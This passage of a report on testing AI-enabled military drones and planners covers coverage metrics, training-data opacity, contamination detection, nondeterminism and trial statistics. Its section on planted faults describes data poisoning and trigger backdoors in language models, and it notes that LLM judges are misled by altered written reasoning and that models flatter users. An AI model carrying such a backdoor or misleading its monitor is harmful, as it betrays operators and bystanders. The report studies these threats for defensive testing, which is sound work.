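The reasoning comes from ordinary software, where tests can't show what part of a program does if that part never runs. The same ought to hold for part of a network that is never active during testing.

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network of six neurons. For the same input, four neurons exceed a threshold of 0, giving 67% coverage, but only one exceeds 0.75, giving 17%. In a real language model, Llama-2, Ren and colleagues measured 96.6% coverage with a threshold of 0.25 and 37.1% with a threshold of 0.75 on the same test set, so a contractor could truthfully report either figure.

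A high coverage score doesn't mean much either. Two inputs could together activate all six neurons in the small network, but those neurons have 64 possible on-off patterns, and the network's output depends on the pattern. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites an experiment in which 25 random inputs covered close to 100% of a network's neurons, and reports that odd behaviour still turned up afterwards. By contrast, Pei and colleagues needed 10,000 images of handwritten digits to reach between 57.7% and 83.6% on three networks. Without knowing the network and the threshold, a tester can't tell whether 80% coverage is thorough or poor.

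Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage helps to find faults. They generated 2,095 test suites for networks that recognise images or steer cars, deliberately raising coverage, and counted a fault whenever a slightly altered image fooled the network. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive relationship between coverage and faults found, and 33 showed a negative one. The images also tended to look less natural as coverage rose. The researchers warn against making coverage the goal of testing, though they don't call it useless. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for earlier, more favourable results. The testers had used programs built to search for failures, and that search probably found the faults regardless of coverage.

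Researchers have since tried to improve on the simple count. Some divide each neuron's normal range into sections and check which sections the tests reach. Others measure how surprising a test input is compared with the training data. Neural Coverage, or NLC, which its developers presented in 2023, has no threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs spread and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, found that adding tests can lower this score. If two tests make a neuron put out +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding two tests that make it put out +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5. NLC's developers dealt with this by counting only the tests that raise the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered it by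 up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

Most of this work used image networks. When Ren and colleagues tried seven coverage measures on language models, they started with 5,000 inputs that a model handled correctly. They added harmless noise to one copy of each input, which left the answer unchanged, and altered a second copy in a way that made the answer wrong. If coverage tracked faults, the second set should have raised it much more than the first, but the difference was only 0.32%. The measures were better at showing whether a test set was varied. Coverage rose with the spread of the inputs in 26 of 33 set-ups, and with the balance between categories in 30. A tester could therefore use neuron coverage to notice that ten thousand test orders are nearly all alike, but not to tell whether the model handles them well. The largest model in the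 experiments had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than Fury's planner reportedly has.

### A strike order in five versions

Testers of conventional software make a large range of inputs manageable by dividing it into equivalence classes, groups of inputs that should produce the same kind of behaviour. They then test one or two inputs from each class. For the survey drone, all distances above 70 metres form one class. "Strike orders against a single vehicle" also sounds like a class.

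Suppose a drone's prompt allows it to strike any vehicle that the commander has named, unless a civilian is within 100 metres. (The rule is invented, and much simpler than real rules of engagement.) Here are five orders from the supposed class:

| Order | Scene | Rules in force | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Strike the truck at the crossroads" | One truck, nobody nearby | As above | Strike |
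| The same words | Two trucks, nobody nearby | As above | Ask which truck |
| The same words | One truck, a bus full of civilians 60 m away | As above | Hold and report |
| The same words | One truck, nobody nearby | The commander must also confirm each strike | Ask for confirmation |
| "Strike the truck once it leaves the crossroads" | One truck, nobody nearby | As above | Wait |

A tester who sampled only the first row would pass a drone that strikes every time. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with an imaginary system that moves units around a theatre of war. The system proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main force, an hour before that force attacks. Both are unit reassignments, so a tester could easily put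 them in one class and test only the harmless one.

Testers can address this by treating the scene and the rules as extra factors and dividing the class further. This works for these five orders because the differences that matter are already known, but the number of cases grows quickly. 200 wordings, 500 scenes and 20 sets of rules make two million cases. Someone has to decide the right response to each, which would take an officer about 17 years of full-time work at a minute per case. Even then, the classes would reflect the differences that matter to an officer, and the model's behaviour may change with something else. It might respond well to "truck" and badly to "lorry", or miss the bus when it is in shadow.

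Designers can make some cases easier to test. If they move the 100-metre check from the prompt into ordinary code, testers can read the threshold and try 99, 100 and 101 metres, as they did with the boundary. Testers would still have to test whatever recognises the people on the bus, which is almost certainly another learned component. The code also can't determine which of two trucks the commander meant.

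### Judging the path as well as the outcome

Suppose the drone in the second row doesn't ask which of the two trucks the commander meant, and hits one that happens to be correct. A test oracle that checks only the result will record a success. A drone that picks between two trucks at random will pass half of its trials on average, and it has a one-in-eight chance of passing three in a row.

A drone may hit the right truck after flying through airspace reserved for friendly helicopters. The Department of Defense notes that reaching the desired end state may not be enough, because how a system does a task affects allies, teammates and bystanders. To catch such failures, testers have to judge the whole sequence of steps, which Richard and colleagues call a trajectory. They list faults that a good final result can hide, including unsafe actions, calls to tools that don't exist, and wasteful plans.

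Checking the path is easy for the survey drone, which has four modes and a short list of permitted switches between them. A planner built on a foundation model has many acceptable routes to the same end, so experts might have to review every step. If a run has 20 steps, a thousand runs would need 20,000 judgements, and some steps look harmless until reviewers see a later one. It takes less work to list a few things that must never happen on any route, such as arming the weapon before the commander confirms, and have a program search the logs for them. This works well for events that the logs record, but no one can write such a check for whether the planner interpreted the commander's intent sensibly.

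Some developers use another language model to read the log and judge it against a written marking scheme. They then have the same problem with the judge. Richard and colleagues report that no such judge did well on every type of task in the first benchmark with expert labels. Other researchers found that verdicts changed when they reworded the marking scheme without altering its meaning. In another experiment, researchers changed an AI system's written reasoning without changing its actions, which raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues consider these judges better suited to exploring results and choosing which runs people should review than to certifying anything.

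### Eight assumptions about the test article

Richard and colleagues studied what established test methods assume about the system being tested. They were interested in agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, call on tools such as databases and sensors, and often keep a memory between tasks. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO organisations, and interviewed a dozen experts in July and August 2026. They kept an assumption only if the description of a method stated it or directly implied it. They found eight and argue that agents weaken all of them.

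The study has considerable limits. It covers command and control, where software advises commanders and coordinates forces, but not drones or vehicles as such. The researchers relied on public documents and acknowledge that classified programmes may already deal with some of the gaps. They found their interviewees through personal relationships. Most importantly, they did no experiments and instead inferred how agents affect test methods from the properties of both, often using literature that predates the use of agents. They give good reasons to distrust some test results, but no figures for how often those results would mislead anyone.

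They also left simpler learned systems out of the study, though they comment on them along the way. They say that three of the assumptions already weaken for a language model or other trained system without any planning or tools, and that its opacity already makes human supervision harder. They connect the other four only with agents:

| Assumption | A single learned component | What an agent adds |
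|---|---|---|
| Testers can describe the relevant behaviour and divide it into classes | Already weaker | The behaviour to judge is a whole sequence of steps |
| Testers know the inputs when they design the test | Mostly holds | The agent looks up information during the task |
| The set of connected tools and systems stays fixed | Mostly holds | New tools or agents can join after testing |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Already weaker | An early difference affects every later step |
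| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Already weaker, as conditions in service change | Memory alters behaviour with no new software version |
| The objective stays the same throughout | Mostly holds | The agent sets and reorders its own intermediate goals |
| Results for a component still hold once it is part of a system | Mostly holds, with ordinary integration tests | One agent's output becomes another's input |
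| A person can understand the system and stop it in time | Partly weaker, because the component is opaque | Speed and delegation leave less time to intervene |

So about half of the assumptions still hold for a target recogniser with a fixed camera and no memory. Testers may not know why it labels something a tank, but they know where its inputs come from and that its objective won't change mid-flight.

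Richard and colleagues attribute unpredictable inputs to agents choosing which sources to consult. This explanation applies less directly to a foundation model that controls a vehicle, which may have no tools or databases. But a drone that chooses where to fly also chooses what its camera will see, so its testers face much the same problem.

Fury, as Scout AI describes it, has more of the properties of an agent. Its large model hands work to smaller ones, so testing each model separately can't show how they behave together.

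## What does training on huge datasets hide from the tester?

Testers who can't read rules out of a network can still examine the data it learned from. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says they should examine both. With a small recogniser, examining the data partly makes up for the lack of written rules. Testers can rarely do this with a commercial foundation model, because the dataset is too large to inspect and the vendor usually keeps it private.

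### What a documented training set shows

Suppose the government owns 40,000 labelled photographs of vehicles and pays a company to train a recogniser on them (the numbers are invented). A tester can count what the photographs show. Perhaps 9,000 show tanks, 300 of those have snow in them, and none of the 300 was taken after dark, which is a good reason to test the recogniser on tanks in snow at night. The tester can also count what appears together. If nearly every tank is on grass and nearly every truck is on a road, the network may have learned to recognise grass instead of tanks, and testing it on a few pictures of tanks on roads would reveal that.

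The proportions of a training set can also cause errors. The department describes one called giraffing, in which a network reports giraffes in pictures that contain none, because its training set had too many pictures with giraffes and too few without. Similarly, a recogniser trained only on photographs that contain military vehicles could report one in a photograph of a farmyard that has none. The labels also need checking. If the people who labelled the photographs called every self-propelled gun a tank, the network will do the same, and a test on data labelled the same way will count the answer as correct.

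Developers typically set aside 10 to 30% of the data for testing. If an independent tester keeps part of that data from the developers, the tester can be sure that the network never learned from that part. This doesn't prove what the network did learn, but it gives testers a good idea of where to look.

A foundation model may learn from trillions of words or billions of images. Looking at a billion images, at one a second without sleeping, would take a person almost 32 years. Software can search much faster, but most of this data has no labels to search for. The National Academies' *Emerging AI Technologies and Future T&E Implications* (2023) explains that developers avoid the cost of labelling by hiding part of each text or image and training the network to predict the missing part. Testers therefore can't use labels to count the images that show tanks or snow. Another network could add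 labels, but its mistakes would affect the count.

### When a test measures memory

Training makes a network more likely to predict whatever came next in its data. If the data contain a test question followed by its answer, the network becomes more likely to give that answer, whether or not it could have worked the answer out. Researchers call this contamination. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on large language models, contamination can badly skew test scores, and larger models have proved more sensitive to it.

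If a tester takes planning exercises from a published staff-college textbook, a model might answer them superbly because the textbook was in its training data. Similarly, if a vendor collected a vehicle's training footage on the same hillside used for the test, a clean run there is weak evidence of how the vehicle will perform on other hillsides.

Testers who have the training data can search it for their test items, though a simple text search misses paraphrased copies, as *LastingBench* (2025) points out. Otherwise they have to infer contamination from the network's behaviour. One approach is to reword each question and compare the network's confidence on the two versions. If it is much more confident on the original, that wording was probably in its training data.

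Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three more elaborate methods on 25 language models:

- LLM Dataset Inference adds up small signs of familiarity over many items, because the evidence from any one item is too weak. It then checks whether the network finds the suspect items more familiar than a comparison set it has never seen. The two sets have to be alike in every other way. If the suspect questions are merely easier, the network will seem to remember them.
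- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is for cases where no such comparison set exists. A separate network writes artificial endings for real texts, and these serve as the comparison.
- CoDeC puts another item from the same test set in front of each question. An example usually makes a network more confident, because it shows the format. A network that has already learned the test set gains little from the example and may even become less confident.

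CoDeC produces a simple score:

contamination score = items on which the example lowers confidence / all items

A score above 0.8 counts as contaminated and one below 0.6 as clean.

The three methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 trials, or 60%, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. Under controlled conditions, Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 judgements. But on OLMo 2, whose developers disclose its training data, it wrongly flagged parts of two benchmarks at all three model sizes. It also failed to detect that several medical models had trained on a set of exam questions, missing every one, so testers can't rely on a clean result either.

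The other two methods had different weaknesses. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was right in only 12 of 32 cases with 2,000 texts per set, because the network that writes the endings needs far more text to write convincing ones. With nearly all the available text, it was right in 23 cases, but a military test set will rarely be that large. CoDeC could distinguish broad kinds of source, but it gave almost the same score to the parts of a dataset that a model had trained on and the parts it hadn't. The researchers used default settings, so careful tuning might improve these results. They also used only text tasks, so the results don't apply directly to models that steer by camera.

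Contamination may be even harder to find in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that existing detectors found little trace of contamination after such models were trained on test questions with worked solutions. Most detectors look for memorized wording, but a model can learn to solve a problem without memorizing its wording.

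Using test items that didn't exist when training ended is easier. Academic researchers do this with new problems from mathematics competitions, and armed forces can go further by writing their own orders and scenarios and keeping them secret. Testers have to keep finding or writing new items, though, because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes, a benchmark that isn't in the training data now may be picked up by a later web crawl. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, every test also gives the vendor the test items, so the contract should forbid training on them.

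### Which conditions are unfamiliar

The training distribution is the range of conditions in the training data and how often each occurs. The National Academies consider it certain that fielded models will meet conditions missing from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated. With the 40,000 photographs, testers can at least list some of these conditions beforehand. With a commercial foundation model, nobody outside the company can say with confidence whether the data included thermal images of vehicles under camouflage netting, and the company may not know either.

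The web has plenty of pictures of tanks and of snow, but a network that handles each well may still fail on a tank in snow seen from above through smoke. Guessing from the subject what the training data covers can therefore mislead testers, which is why the Department of Defense wants them to check how often conditions occur together in the data.

The department also warns that large errors are not unusual in learned components, especially for inputs far from the centre of the training data. Testers have no theory like aerodynamics to predict where those errors will occur, but knowing the training distribution would narrow the search.

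Even a perfect record of the distribution wouldn't be enough, because the most important events may be rare. If one patrol image in 10,000 shows an ambush, a faithful sample of 40,000 images contains about four. The department notes that for missions like this, a representative dataset is insufficient and may even be counterproductive. Developers would have to include far more ambushes than patrols encounter, and testers would then have to make sure that the network didn't report ambushes where there were none.

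### Retraining on military data

These models are trained mostly on civilian data because there isn't much military data to collect. Few photographs exist of an enemy's newest vehicle, and the best ones are probably classified. So a military customer may fine-tune a commercial model, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset of the customer's own. Fine-tuning uses the same penalties and small corrections as the original training.

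Adapting a foundation model can fix many of its weaknesses. A model trained on few infrared images can learn to interpret them, and a language model can learn a service's abbreviations and the exact format of its orders. The National Academies say that adapting a foundation model takes less development and testing than building the same application from scratch, which is a large part of its appeal.

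But fine-tuning does not protect the network's existing skills. Many skills depend on the same parameters, so a change that makes the network better at recognising tanks in infrared images may make it worse at recognising school buses. If the new data contain no buses, training does not penalise the network for getting worse at them. Researchers call this loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting. Developers can limit it by mixing in some of the original training data, but the customer rarely has those data. A small dataset also makes the network more likely to memorise the few examples it contains, and then it does well on those and badly on similar ones.

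The National Academies want testers to try a retrained model under the old conditions as well as the new ones. For the recogniser, this means running the earlier tests again. For a foundation model, nobody has a full list of the old conditions, so testers can rerun only the tests they have. They may also struggle to trace a failure, since the fault could lie in the original model, the retraining or an interaction between them. If a drone, a boat and a truck use the same original model, they may share its faults and fail in the same kind of scene.

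Developers can add synthetic data, such as computer-generated pictures of a vehicle that nobody has photographed in snow. But nobody knows beforehand which features the network will use. Rendered tanks may have slightly sharper edges than real ones, for example, and a network might rely on that difference even though a person would ignore it. The Department of Defense suggests comparing the statistics of the synthetic and real images, then watching during training for a gap in performance between the two. This requires some real images, which may not exist for the rarest scenes.

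### Faults that someone plants

Much of the training data comes from the public web, where an adversary can publish material for developers to collect, an attack called data poisoning. The National Academies describe an adversary who uploads pictures of jets to change how a network represents jets, and they call such attacks almost impossible to detect.

Attackers who tamper with training data often aim to plant a backdoor, a fault that appears only in response to a trigger such as an unusual phrase. Without the trigger, the network behaves normally and passes its tests. Testers are very unlikely to find the trigger by chance. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word phrases, and a million test orders would include almost none of them.

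*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents in the training data matters much more than their percentage. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would protect the largest models because their datasets are so big. The team trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

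That backdoor was crude, since it only made the model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor.

A more complicated fault may need more poisoned data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that behaviour planted in models that act as agents survived later training when poisoned text made up 0.1% of the data. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, though even 1.4% would be alarming in an armed drone. These results are preliminary because they come from single training runs. At the 0.1% level, the behaviour hardly appeared after the first stage of training and became common only after the second, perhaps because the model had to learn to follow instructions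 first. A tester who checked the model only after the first stage would probably have passed it.

Poison can also work without a trigger, by giving a model a general preference. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models that learned, from material planted in public discussions, to favour one answer. After training on instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. This forgetting is useful, and larger models may lose more of what an adversary plants. But the largest of these models was far smaller than the planner in Fury, and the trend may not continue that far.

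Retraining can also introduce new poisoned data. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors during fine-tuning, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. A military customer at least has a chance of inspecting its own small dataset, but not the vendor's.

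### What a tester can get from a vendor

A government tester can demand what the contract provides for, which often isn't much. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase, 2025) gives the example of an agency that buys small drones to search disaster sites. Operators send the drones text messages, which an onboard language model turns into commands. The agency knows nothing about the model or its training data and can't change either. It can only test the finished drones before it commits to a large purchase, for example by checking that they understand "make a left turn" and "after 50 ft".

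The Department of Defense advises testers to get involved before anyone signs a contract. They can ask for data cards, which describe where the data came from and how the developers processed it, and for a record of how the model performed during development. They should also find out exactly what the training rewarded, in case it differs from what the mission needs. Vendors may withhold some of this as intellectual property. The department suggests asking for bids with different levels of disclosure, so that a programme can compare the price of the information with the cost of the extra testing needed without it. This seems sensible, though it works only if some vendor is willing to disclose. As of February 2025, the department had issued no official guidance on how to comply with its rules for checking training data.

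Open weights give testers more access to a model, but the developer may still keep the training data private. Weights are the network's parameters, and a developer who publishes them lets anyone download the model and run it. Testers can then keep an exact copy, so the test article can't change without their knowledge. They can also run secret test items on their own computers and read the probabilities that contamination detectors need. Zarzecki and colleagues could run their detectors on Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2, but couldn't check the results because the companies haven't fully disclosed the training data.

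| What the tester wants to know or do | Recogniser with a government-owned image set | Open weights, undisclosed data | Closed model on a vendor's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a test item was in the training data | Look it up | Infer it from behaviour, unreliably | Infer it with even less information |
| Find out how many tanks in snow it saw | Count them | Not possible | Ask the vendor, who may not know |
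| Look for planted faults | Inspect the data and the network | Inspect the network only | Try inputs and hope |
| Keep the version fixed | Yes | Yes | Only if the vendor agrees |
| Retrain it with the old data mixed in | Yes | No, only with new data | Only if the vendor does it |

Some developers, including the makers of OLMo 2, publish both model weights and training data. Testers can then search the data for a particular item, but no one could read all of it in a lifetime.

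### Whether broad training makes up for this

Supporters of foundation models can reply that a tester needs to know the training data mainly because small networks fail on anything that data doesn't include. The car that drove off the cliff had trained only on roads with a rise at the edge. A model trained on billions of images would presumably have had examples of cliffs, along with snow, smoke, mud and dirty lenses. If broad training covers more of the conditions a system will meet, a foundation model could be safer than a recogniser with documented training data, even though testers know less about it.

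This is plausible, but there is little evidence that it holds for military scenes. The National Academies wrote in 2023 that adapted foundation models can perform extremely well, but can do worse than dedicated models when they move to a new environment or must keep learning as conditions change. The Academies gave no figures, and the models have improved a lot since then. In 2025, Chandrasekaran and colleagues still warned that language models may not generalise beyond their training data.

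The argument is also hard to test without knowing the training data. To show that a model copes with unfamiliar scenes, testers need scenes that they know are unfamiliar to it. If it recognises a tank under netting, it may have generalised from other tanks, or it may have seen hundreds of tanks under netting in training. The difference matters to a tester who wants to predict how the model will do with a new kind of camouflage, though not to an operator who meets only tanks under netting.

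Designers can also make networks more robust without making them larger. The National Academies describe networks with built-in knowledge, such as the laws of physics or geometry. These can be fairly small, need less data and may generalise better beyond that data, at least where the built-in knowledge applies. Such knowledge could help a system predict how a vehicle moves on ice, but probably wouldn't help it work out what a commander meant by "the truck".

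A programme could test the argument fairly by running a foundation model and a dedicated recogniser on the same unpublished photographs, which the armed forces took after both systems had finished training. It should report the worst results as well as the average, because a foundation model could easily do better on average by coping with snow and smoke, yet still make a few bizarre mistakes that the recogniser would not.

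## How many trials are needed when the same order can produce different behaviour?

Testers may need thousands of trials to find a mistake that a system makes once in a thousand orders. The survey drone needed far fewer, because its code had a known threshold and did the same thing every time. A foundation model may respond to an order correctly in one trial and wrongly in the next, even when nothing has changed. A single success therefore shows only that the model can succeed, and testers have to estimate how often it does.

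### Why the same order can give different outputs

The most obvious cause of the variation is the random sampling of tokens. Testers can switch it off by setting the temperature to zero. They can also fix the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, so that the generator repeats the same draws. But neither setting guarantees the same output.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Suppose a computer kept only three digits of every number. Adding 0.4 to 100 would give 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If the computer added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a network does billions of additions for each token, and their order slightly affects the result.

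Graphics processors, the chips that run most large models, change the order in which they add numbers to suit the workload. A server usually processes requests from several users together, in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chip with two processing units that has to add four numbers for each request. With one request, each unit adds two of the numbers and the chip combines the results. With four requests, each unit has enough work to add all four numbers of a request in sequence. A user's output can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Willison (2025) quotes a post in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab says this varying load is the main reason hosted models can answer the same prompt differently.

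These differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one run in which "know" was more likely than "have", by 49.75% to 43.91%, and another in which "have" was more likely, by 46.65% to 46.64%. The model's choice of word then affects everything it writes afterwards. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) processed 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but once one token differed, the rest usually diverged immediately.

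A planner on a shared server could therefore give a different plan on a busy day. A small model running alone on a drone does not share batches with other requests, but its results could still differ from laboratory results if the drone uses different chips. Yuan and colleagues tried 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size at temperature zero. On competition mathematics, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations. The variation disappeared when they used 32-bit arithmetic instead of a common 16-bit format, which suggests that rounding caused it.

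On a live platform, rounding is probably a smaller problem than changes in the input. The light and a drone's position always change a little, so its camera never gives the model exactly the same picture twice.

### How much repeated runs differ

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. Accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs. GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times to only half of the college mathematics questions. It got 88% of them right at least once but only 44% right every time. On a set of logic puzzles, it got 99.6% right in all ten runs. The variation depended heavily on the task and tended to grow with the length of the output. These models are now old, and the team could only guess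 at what happened on the companies' servers, but a small model run on the team's own hardware without speed optimisations gave identical output every time.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is a newer study of agents, which are more like a mission planner because they work through long chains of steps. It tested 12 set-ups on 500 software repair problems, ten times each, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, and setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. In one pair of attempts at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens, then "Let me search" in one attempt and "Let me check" in the other. In the first, it looked in a single file and put the repair in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and succeeded.

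Other results vary less. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of GPT-4o mini on 1,540 questions at temperature zero, with scores within 0.84 percentage points of each other. Runs with similar totals can still differ by category, though. Two of those runs differed by only one correct answer overall, but the score fell in one category of question and rose in two others.

Testers also have to decide which differences matter. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), the wording of outputs at temperature zero differed about 1% to 7% of the time, but more than 99% of outputs had the same meaning, according to a language model that compared them. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs in which agents used software tools. The agents reliably chose the same tools in the same order but varied the details they passed to each tool, and this variation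 had no significant effect on success. Such variation could matter more in an order to a drone, where the details could include the target's coordinates.

### What a fixed seed can show

Engineers can make a model give the same output for the same input by fixing the sequence in which the chips add numbers, but this makes the chips less efficient. Zhao and colleagues report that earlier methods cut the amount of work a server could do by up to 74%. Their system and one from Gond and colleagues are both designed to reduce this loss. The guarantee of identical output holds when other requests on the server change, but not when the type of chip, the version of the low-level software or the number format changes.

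Fixing the random seed helps engineers replay a failed run and look for the cause, but it's much less useful for predicting the next mission. Suppose a model, with random sampling, would send a drone to the wrong truck in 5% of attempts at a certain order. With a fixed seed and identical inputs, it will make the same choice every time. If that choice is correct, a hundred repeats will give a hundred successes but no more evidence than one trial. In service, a shadow or a different word in the order changes the probabilities, and the old result may no longer apply.

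Designers can tolerate variation in a model's output if they control how the rest of the system uses it. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) distinguishes variation in a model's output from variation in the process that uses it. If ordinary code turns two differently worded plans into the same command, the drone does the same thing. When a system allows more freedom than that, testers have to repeat the same order and count how often each behaviour occurs.

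### How many clean trials a claim takes

Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers commonly rule out any failure rate that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out, called the 95% upper bound, comes from this equation:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

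The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The exact equation gives these trial counts:

| Reliability to show | Clean trials needed | Time at four flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 8 days |
| 95% | 59 | 15 days |
| 99% | 299 | 75 days |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | About 2 years |
| 99.9999% | About 3 million | About 2,050 years |

The rate of four flights a day is invented, and a busy range might manage more or fewer. If the platform is a munition, every trial also destroys it. At an illustrative $50,000 each, 299 shots would cost about $15 million and 2,995 about $150 million. The film of Fury shows one strike. Even if Scout AI's account is entirely accurate, one success in one trial is compatible with any failure rate up to 95%.

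Translation of orders takes far less time to test than flight. The disaster-search drone that Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe could sit on a bench and receive 2,995 different text orders, one every ten seconds, in just over eight hours. Simulation makes flight tests faster too, provided its results hold for the real platform.

Requiring zero failures can also reject a good system. A system that fails once in a thousand trials fails a tenth as often as a 99% requirement allows, but it has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. Testers can allow for one failure by planning 473 trials from the start. They can't repair the fault after a failure and still count the earlier successes, because the repaired system is a new test article.

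### Missions with many steps

If a mission has 50 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole mission succeeds about 60% of the time. For the mission to succeed 95% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.9% of the time. Showing that for one kind of step takes 2,995 trials without a failure. Testing whole missions may take less work, since 59 without a failure are enough to show 95%. But those 59 support a claim only about similar missions, and if a mission fails, the testers still have to work out which step went wrong.

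This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody corrects errors. If the system corrects nine out of ten errors, a 99% success rate per step effectively becomes 99.9%, and the mission succeeds about 95% of the time. But an early error can also cause later ones. A drone that goes to the wrong crossroads will probably look for the truck in the wrong place.

### Trials that resemble each other

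The results from Bjarnason and colleagues show why repeated trials of one task give less information than trials of different tasks. One of their agents had an average success rate of 34.4% and solved 15.5% of the problems in all five attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have done so for only about 0.5% of them. The figure was higher because the agent could solve some problems nearly every time. Repeating an easy problem adds successes but gives little information about the hard ones.

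Suppose testers run 300 drone trials, ten in each of 30 scenarios, and the results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3. If the drone fails 10% of all trials, this means that a failure in one trial raises the chance of failure in another trial of the same scenario to 37%. Statisticians have a standard correction for this, in which m is the number of trials per scenario and r is the correlation:

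effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r) = 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 81

If all 300 trials succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3.7% instead of 1%. Getting as much information as about 300 independent trials provide would take 111 scenarios with ten trials each. Repeating the original 30 scenarios more times could never be enough, because even unlimited repeats would provide only as much information as 100 independent trials. Testers should therefore repeat each scenario a few times to see whether the result varies, and spend the rest of the budget on new scenarios.

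The correction is only a rough guide here, because statisticians developed it for estimating averages, not for test records with no failures. Testers also have to guess the correlation, because they can't measure it when all 300 trials succeeded.

### Planning an experiment

In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, O'Brien (2025) tries to apply such statistical habits to testing language models. She is a former chief evaluator at the Army Evaluation Center, and the paper appeared in the September 2025 issue of the ITEA Journal, a periodical for professional testers. She points out that the usual pass-or-fail statistics need trials that are independent and interchangeable. For independence, testers have to check that the model's input doesn't still include earlier prompts. Wiping a system's memory before each trial makes the trials independent, but soldiers will use the system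 with its memory intact.

To make trials interchangeable, testers have to control the factors that may affect the result. O'Brien groups these under users, tasks, documents, the system and its answers. She writes mainly about software that answers questions from a collection of documents, so some of her factors, such as footnotes, have little relevance for a drone. The factors concerning users and their prompts apply well to drones, because a tired operator with a tight deadline will probably word an order differently from an engineer at a desk.

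O'Brien also suggests tests for particular weaknesses. One is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Models learn it when people score their answers in training, because agreeable answers tend to get better scores. Another is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer a question that runs from B to A. Here are some of her tests, with invented examples for an orchestrator:

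| What the tester varies | O'Brien's test | Example for an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | The same prompt with and without the error | "Hold at Bravo" and "Hold at Brvao" |
| False statements by the user | A prompt that the model should contradict | "The road is empty, so strike the truck", with a bus in view |
| Negation | Prompts with words such as "except" | "Send every boat except 3 to Line Bravo" |
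| Missing information | A question whose right answer is "I don't know" | An order for a boat that isn't in the fleet |
| Direction of a fact | The same fact asked about both ways | "Which boat is Kestrel?" and "What is boat 4's call sign?" |

She also suggests asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, to see whether the model abandons it. An orchestrator that changes targets whenever a commander sounds doubtful would be dangerous. Chandrasekaran and colleagues propose a related test of whether their search drone recognises that it can't carry out an order such as "fly through the debris".

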